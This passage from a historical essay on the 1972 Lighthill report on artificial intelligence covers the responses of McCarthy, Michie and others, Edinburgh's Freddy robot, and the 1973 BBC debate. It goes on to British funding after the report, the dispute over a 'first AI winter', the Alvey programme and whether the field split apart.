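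The wind-tunnel comparison is good but awkward for Michie, because aerodynamics had equations that designers could use. He admitted that the equivalent theory for AI was "at a primitive stage", and his comment lists methods of search, recognition and learning without a theory that joins them. McCarthy wrote more bluntly that much AI work had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody makes a computer do something no computer has done before and publishes the fact without explaining which mechanism made it possible. He judged the field only moderately successful, progressing faster than most social sciences but slower than many physical sciences.

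Needham doubted that there was much between A and C. The only reason he could offer for thinking otherwise was that people can try to make machines do "complicated and useless things". But he did not want AI research to stop. He considered "artificial intelligence" a harmful label for a very mixed set of activities, and opposed any policy for or against the whole set. He thought a ban would punish sound attempts to program new and difficult tasks, while special treatment would waste money. For Needham, then, it was more useful to ask about each project in category B than to ask whether the category had failed.

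Longuet-Higgins wanted to know which science a project would enrich. He criticised an SRC panel for grouping under "machine intelligence" several subjects that did not seem to require the study of human thought. He pointed out that analytical chemistry would also qualify by the panel's standard. He believed that the main scientific value of AI was to make theories of the mind precise. A psychologist who writes a theory as a program soon finds out what is wrong with it, because the program visibly does the wrong thing when it runs.

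He proposed the name "cognitive science" for the whole enterprise and divided it into mathematical, linguistic, psychological and physiological parts. He also had some sympathy with Sutherland's "basic" research, because he thought that certain problems recur throughout the subject. Proving a theorem, following one voice at a cocktail party and reading an aunt's bad handwriting all seemed to him to require the same skill of bringing together a wide range of knowledge in an instant. In his view, B's general questions belonged to cognitive science, but the reason for asking them was to understand the human mind, a condition McCarthy would not have accepted.

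### Freddy

The British robot at issue was Edinburgh's Freddy. According to Williams's *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics*, the name was an acronym for a friendly robot meant for education, discussion and entertainment, among other things. The first version, which ran from 1969 to 1971, had a camera and bump sensors on a small moving platform. Freddy II, which ran from 1973 to 1976, had a proper hand. Lighthill finished his text in July 1972, before Freddy II began running, so he could not have seen the machine Edinburgh is now known for.

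Freddy II assembled wooden toys, including a car and a boat, from parts its operators tipped out in a heap. It had a two-fingered gripper above a table that moved from side to side. An overhead camera picked up the outline of each part, and the program compared it with stored descriptions. If some parts covered others, the robot moved them apart and looked again. After finding and laying out the pieces, it put them together by feel. The team had to build the vision system and the programming tools as well as the robot. To teach it a new toy, they spent an hour or two showing it the parts and a day or two programming the movements.

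Freddy performed better than Lighthill's description of hand-eye machines suggested. Its performance was still consistent with his rule that programs worked only with detailed human knowledge of the task, since people had to program each assembly. Freddy also contributed to practical automation. Programming every movement was tedious, so members of the team developed RAPT, a language in which an engineer describes how the objects should fit together instead of how the arm should move.

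### The BBC debate

Lighthill defended his view on *Controversy*, a television series in which a speaker put a contentious thesis to a panel of opponents and an audience at the Royal Institution in London (Cole, 2017). Edinburgh's AI applications institute (AIAI) keeps a recording, which its *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* dates to June 1973. Sir George Porter chaired the debate, and the panel consisted of Michie, McCarthy and Gregory.

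According to the BBC's listing, *The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, Lighthill was very pessimistic about giving robots anything like human intelligence, even with the largest computers. This claim is narrower than the one in his report. Someone could agree that a general-purpose robot was out of reach and still think the research was worth funding.

McCarthy's notes show that he meant to use this gap. He wrote that to refute Lighthill, it should be enough to show that there are real questions about intellectual mechanisms that experiments can answer. His examples included how to represent a scene, the laws of motion or another person's state of mind. He defended toy problems by asking whether Lighthill would do genetics on elephants. Geneticists prefer fruit flies because they breed quickly, and McCarthy borrowed a Soviet colleague's remark that chess was the fruit fly of AI. In reply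 to the speculation about childbirth, he suggested that it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist review AI.

Michie could cite Freddy as an example, and the programme showed it along with Shakey, a wheeled robot from the Stanford Research Institute that planned its own routes around a set of rooms. Gregory, the psychologist on the panel, had long argued that seeing is a kind of guessing, in which the brain uses stored knowledge to decide what is probably there. On that view, machine vision research matters to psychology because researchers have to find out how much knowledge seeing requires.

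In a letter to the broadcast's producer, McCarthy (1974) called the editing fair but regretted that it cut Lighthill's remark that hydrodynamics, too, was to some extent played out. McCarthy thought the remark could have helped viewers who knew more about physics than about AI judge how much weight to give Lighthill's pessimism.

### A general-purpose robot in 2025

In March 2025 Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics, a model that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and controls a pair of robot arms. The company tested it on 20 short tasks without extra training for them, and it succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of them. For six harder tasks, such as folding a paper fox and packing a lunch box, engineers trained specialised versions on 2,000 to 5,000 human demonstrations per task. These versions succeeded 79% of the time on average and packed the lunch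 box in every trial.

One model had therefore learned a range of jobs that nobody in 1973 could have programmed into a single robot, but people still had to supply a lot of knowledge about the harder ones. Packing the lunch box takes over two minutes, so 2,000 demonstrations of it would take at least 67 hours, much longer than Freddy's team needed to program a new toy.

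## What did the report recommend, and what followed?

Lighthill advised the SRC indirectly, by forecasting that category B would lose prestige and then funding. His published text contains no budget and names no project to close. British AI research went through a lean decade afterwards, most visibly at Edinburgh, but there is little evidence that his report caused a slump in the United States.

### Advice in the form of a forecast

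Lighthill's survey offered general considerations and no "detailed costed recommendations". He expected the SRC's ordinary boards and committees to decide on particular grants, using specialist reports on computing science and neurobiology. His comments on British projects, which only the council saw, may have been more direct.

Lighthill's forecast covered the next 25 years. He pictured AI's record so far as two modest peaks, A and C, with a valley, B, between them, and he expected the peaks to grow and move apart. Research that helped an established field would gain prestige and strength from that field. Continued failure in B would reduce B's prestige, and a loss of funding would "ultimately follow". He expected AI to break up eventually as a single subject because of each area's ties to its own field of application.

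Lighthill advised people in category A to choose real problems, learn the technology and economics behind them, and work closely with control engineers. He saw a new £40 million Japanese programme to automate factory assembly as a model to follow. He also pointed to computer-aided design, where general research had come first and individual industries had then developed specialised versions. He thought even theorem proving would gain from closer observation of how mathematicians prove theorems.

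The report recommended that people in category C stay close to experimental data, such as reaction times and the kinds of mistakes people make in different tasks. Work on robots for assembly would become part of category A, and work on robots meant for comparison with human behaviour would become part of C. Only work on general-purpose robots would have no place in either category.

The published report does not call for a virtual halt to British AI research, although Daniel Crevier claimed in his 1993 history of AI that Lighthill had called for one. Lighthill expected substantial advances in both A and C. Crevier's mistake is understandable, because many researchers regarded B as the centre of the subject and so saw a case against B as a case against AI. Forecasting that a subject will lose its funding is also hardly neutral when the forecast is addressed to the body that funds it. Lighthill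 acknowledged that the council's decisions could strongly influence the field's future in Britain.

### What the other contributors wanted

Sutherland wanted to train people before spending much money. He thought Britain had little first-class basic AI research, and that much of the work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. He saw no point in spending a sum like £1 million at once, because Britain had too few good people to use it. He proposed sending young researchers to the United States, particularly to Minsky's laboratory at MIT, and bringing Americans to Britain. He also wanted anyone in Britain who could make a real contribution to basic AI research to get generous support for five to seven years, including studentships to train others.

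This plan depended on the PDP-10, the computer most American AI researchers used. Without one, American visitors could not run their programs in Britain, and British students returning from America could not continue the work they had begun there. Michie wanted the same machine, which its manufacturer, DEC, had renamed the DECsystem-10, more for the growing stock of American AI software that ran on it than for its design. He wrote that asking AI researchers to use general scientific software instead would be like asking plasma physicists to make do with particle accelerators.

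Michie found it embarrassing that Britain had to import the machine. To avoid doing so again, he planned a development project that would write AI software for British computers and collect useful programs in a documented common library. It would be running at full speed by about 1977. British groups would also get access to American programs, either through a link to the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet, or by making their own computers imitate American ones.

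Sutherland and Michie disagreed about which part of the SRC should fund AI. Sutherland thought it did not belong under the Engineering Board and suggested a panel on cognitive processes that would report directly to the Science Board. Michie preferred to leave the work nearest to Lighthill's category A with the Engineering Board and give the work nearest to category C to the Science Board. This was close to Lighthill's division, except that Michie wanted the Engineering Board to keep funding experimental robots and new programming languages.

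Another SRC document also supported Michie. A long-range panel of computer professionals had recommended special encouragement for the machine-oriented part of AI, which he took to mean A and B together. The council therefore had both Lighthill's lay opinion against B and specialist advice to do more for it.

Needham opposed any general policy on AI, which left the council to judge each project separately. For technological projects, Longuet-Higgins suggested asking what the project is meant to achieve, what resources it needs and how likely it is to succeed. This was probably the most useful advice in the volume for a grants committee, because the committee could follow it without first settling what AI was.

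### Edinburgh after the report

The SRC followed Lighthill's division and funded A and C separately. Letters that Agar found in Michie's papers show that American researchers tried to change the SRC's mind. Nilsson and ten others, from the Stanford Research Institute, Stanford, MIT and the University of Southern California, wrote to Flowers in May 1973. Charles Rosen of the Stanford Research Institute wrote two weeks later.

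In December a correspondent named Rutovitz offered a practical example of category B, a planned vehicle that would crawl across Mars. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so it would have to deal with many obstacles by itself. But Lighthill had already listed space exploration under A, and could have answered that the example supported him. The letters did not change the council's policy.

Edinburgh University reorganised its AI research in 1974. According to Howe, a committee under Norman Feather consulted people inside and outside the university and recommended keeping the subject but scrapping the School of Artificial Intelligence. A single Department of Artificial Intelligence replaced it, with Meltzer as head. Michie got a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit, and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex.

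Lighthill's report was only one cause of this. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) describes earlier friction over administrative work and access to computers, which became so serious that the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group to another department. Howe attributes the Feather review to the School's failure to calm its senior staff. Lighthill's report probably made reconciliation harder, since Longuet-Higgins had sided with Lighthill in print.

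By 1979 the new department had only four academic staff, according to Williams and colleagues. Part of the decline came from the departure that year of Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, who joined the university's computer scientists.

The department also did important work while funding was scarce. David Warren designed the Edinburgh version of Prolog, a language in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. In 1977 he and two colleagues described a Prolog compiler for the DECsystem-10, the machine Michie and Sutherland had asked for. The same year, Geoffrey Hinton completed an Edinburgh doctorate on vision under Longuet-Higgins. Hinton later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks.

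### How much support did Britain withdraw?

The effect on the whole country is harder to measure. Howe writes of a "massive loss of confidence in AI by the academic establishment" that lasted a decade. An unsigned introduction to the online copy of Lighthill and colleagues contains almost the same sentence, so one writer probably copied the other, and the two should count as one source. Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research "dried up quickly". Neither writer gives SRC grant totals, which would be better evidence than recollections.

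Accounts also disagree about which universities kept their support. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their standard AI textbook, write that the British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities. Others name three: Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Part of the difference may come from how people define AI and government support. Longuet-Higgins, for example, continued to work on computer vision at Sussex, but he called himself a cognitive scientist and held a Royal Society professorship, so his post did not depend on the SRC.

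### Was there an AI winter?

Popular histories often describe the years from 1974 to 1980 as the first AI winter, with Lighthill's report as its cause in Britain and an influence on funders in America. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes this in "There Was No 'First AI Winter'" (*Communications of the ACM*, December 2023).

Haigh counted the members of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, having grown about 23% a year, slightly faster than before Lighthill's report. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books throughout the 1970s. In 1979 AI researchers founded the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

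These figures are strong evidence against a general decline of the field. They are weaker evidence about funding, because people can join a society without having a grant, and they hardly show what happened in Britain, because SIGART belonged to an American society. Haigh concedes that the few famous laboratories may have suffered while interest grew elsewhere.

If American AI laboratories did suffer, American politics is a better explanation than Lighthill's report. ARPA, the US defence research agency, had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world, mostly at MIT and Stanford and without formal competitive review. Haigh writes that in 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding work not directly related to military needs, because of Vietnam-era fears about military influence over universities. That law would have hurt these laboratories even without Lighthill's report. Howe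 thinks the report also damaged confidence in AI in the United States, though less than in Britain. He gives no example of an American funder who acted on it.

"AI winter" is therefore a reasonable name for what happened to basic AI research in Britain, but not to the field worldwide in the 1970s. Haigh accepts that a real winter began in the late 1980s, after a boom in expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists.

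### Alvey and Lighthill's later view

In October 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI research for the council, by then the Science and Engineering Research Council. Lighthill had thanked both men in 1972, and neither was an obvious opponent of his. Yet Agar reports that their recommendations included a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

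By this time expert systems had made AI look useful to industry, and Japan had started its Fifth Generation project to build computers suited to AI. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which paid for joint research by companies and universities. Howe writes that Edinburgh's Prolog strongly influenced the Japanese project, so the shrunken department had helped create the competition that led Britain to fund AI again. Alvey helped the department's academic staff grow from 4 to 15.

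Lighthill welcomed the Alvey plans in a letter of 17 November 1982 to John Kingman, the council's chairman, but did not think they corrected a mistake of his. He claimed that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie moved to the sidelines, and suggested that Kingman ask the university's principal. The reorganisation may well have reduced the quarrelling, and the department's research was good, but its staff of four is poor evidence that AI work flourished there. Michie was still complaining in 1980 that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty.

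The Alvey programme insisted on industrial partners, which was consistent with Lighthill's advice for category A. But it also supported work he had discouraged. Edinburgh's new projects included natural language and mathematical reasoning, and Alvey funded a five-year project there to recognise continuous speech in real time. Lighthill had thought earlier spending on speech recognition was wasted.

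### Two explanations of Lighthill's advice

Agar attributes the advice to Lighthill's lifelong view that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. For example, Lighthill delayed a famous 1952 paper on aerodynamic noise by sixteen months to rewrite it so that engine designers could understand it. Ten years later he told a meeting of applied mathematicians that a successful school needed some members in close contact with the places where people used its work.

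In 1982 the sociologist James Fleck had offered a different explanation, which was that Lighthill was defending established disciplines against a newcomer. Fleck noted that AI's concentration of talent, its publicity and its emphasis on research over teaching had annoyed departments with heavy teaching loads. Lighthill's plan would have suited those departments because it left little for a separate AI department to do.

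Agar's explanation works better for category A and Fleck's for category C. Lighthill approved of C as knowledge worth having for its own sake. A preference for practical problems does not easily explain that approval, unless a psychologist's data also count as practical. The commercial interests of Michie's group are another difficulty for Agar's view. In 1969 Michie and Howe had founded Conversational Software Ltd to sell the POP-2 language to industry and universities. Agar himself asks whether Lighthill knew of Michie's commercial work or chose to set it aside.

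### Did the field split?

By 1997, when Lighthill's 25-year forecast ended, AI had become more specialised, as he had expected. Speech recognition, computer vision and robotics had their own conferences and methods. Edinburgh set up a separate department of cognitive science in 1985. In a 2023 lecture on the history of AI as a brand, Haigh points out that from the 1970s to the 1990s the name "AI" covered only programs that manipulate symbols, while neural network researchers used labels such as "pattern recognition". In a 1986 interview, Lighthill said that AI had developed "very much as I forecast".

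But the field had stayed together, with its own societies, textbooks and degree courses, and some of its applied work had produced general tools. In the late 1970s, for example, Stanford researchers removed the medical knowledge from MYCIN, a program that diagnosed blood infections. This left a reasoning program, EMYCIN, to which other people could add rules about a different subject, such as lung disease. They still had to collect those rules from specialists, as Lighthill would have predicted, but they did not have to write a new program for each subject.

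Williams records that the University of Edinburgh merged its departments of artificial intelligence, cognitive science and computer science in 1998. The merger brought A and C under one administration, the opposite of the forecast.

Haigh's lecture suggests why AI survived as a single field without an agreed theory. Whether a project was called AI often depended more on its people, institutions and funders than on its technical content, and the label helped researchers attract money and students. Lighthill expected the field to split up because its intellectual links were weak, but he underestimated how well a shared name could hold it together.

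His forecast that B would lose its funding is harder to judge. It came true in Britain for some years, but the SRC had read the forecast before it made its funding decisions, so the outcome is poor evidence that B would have failed without them.
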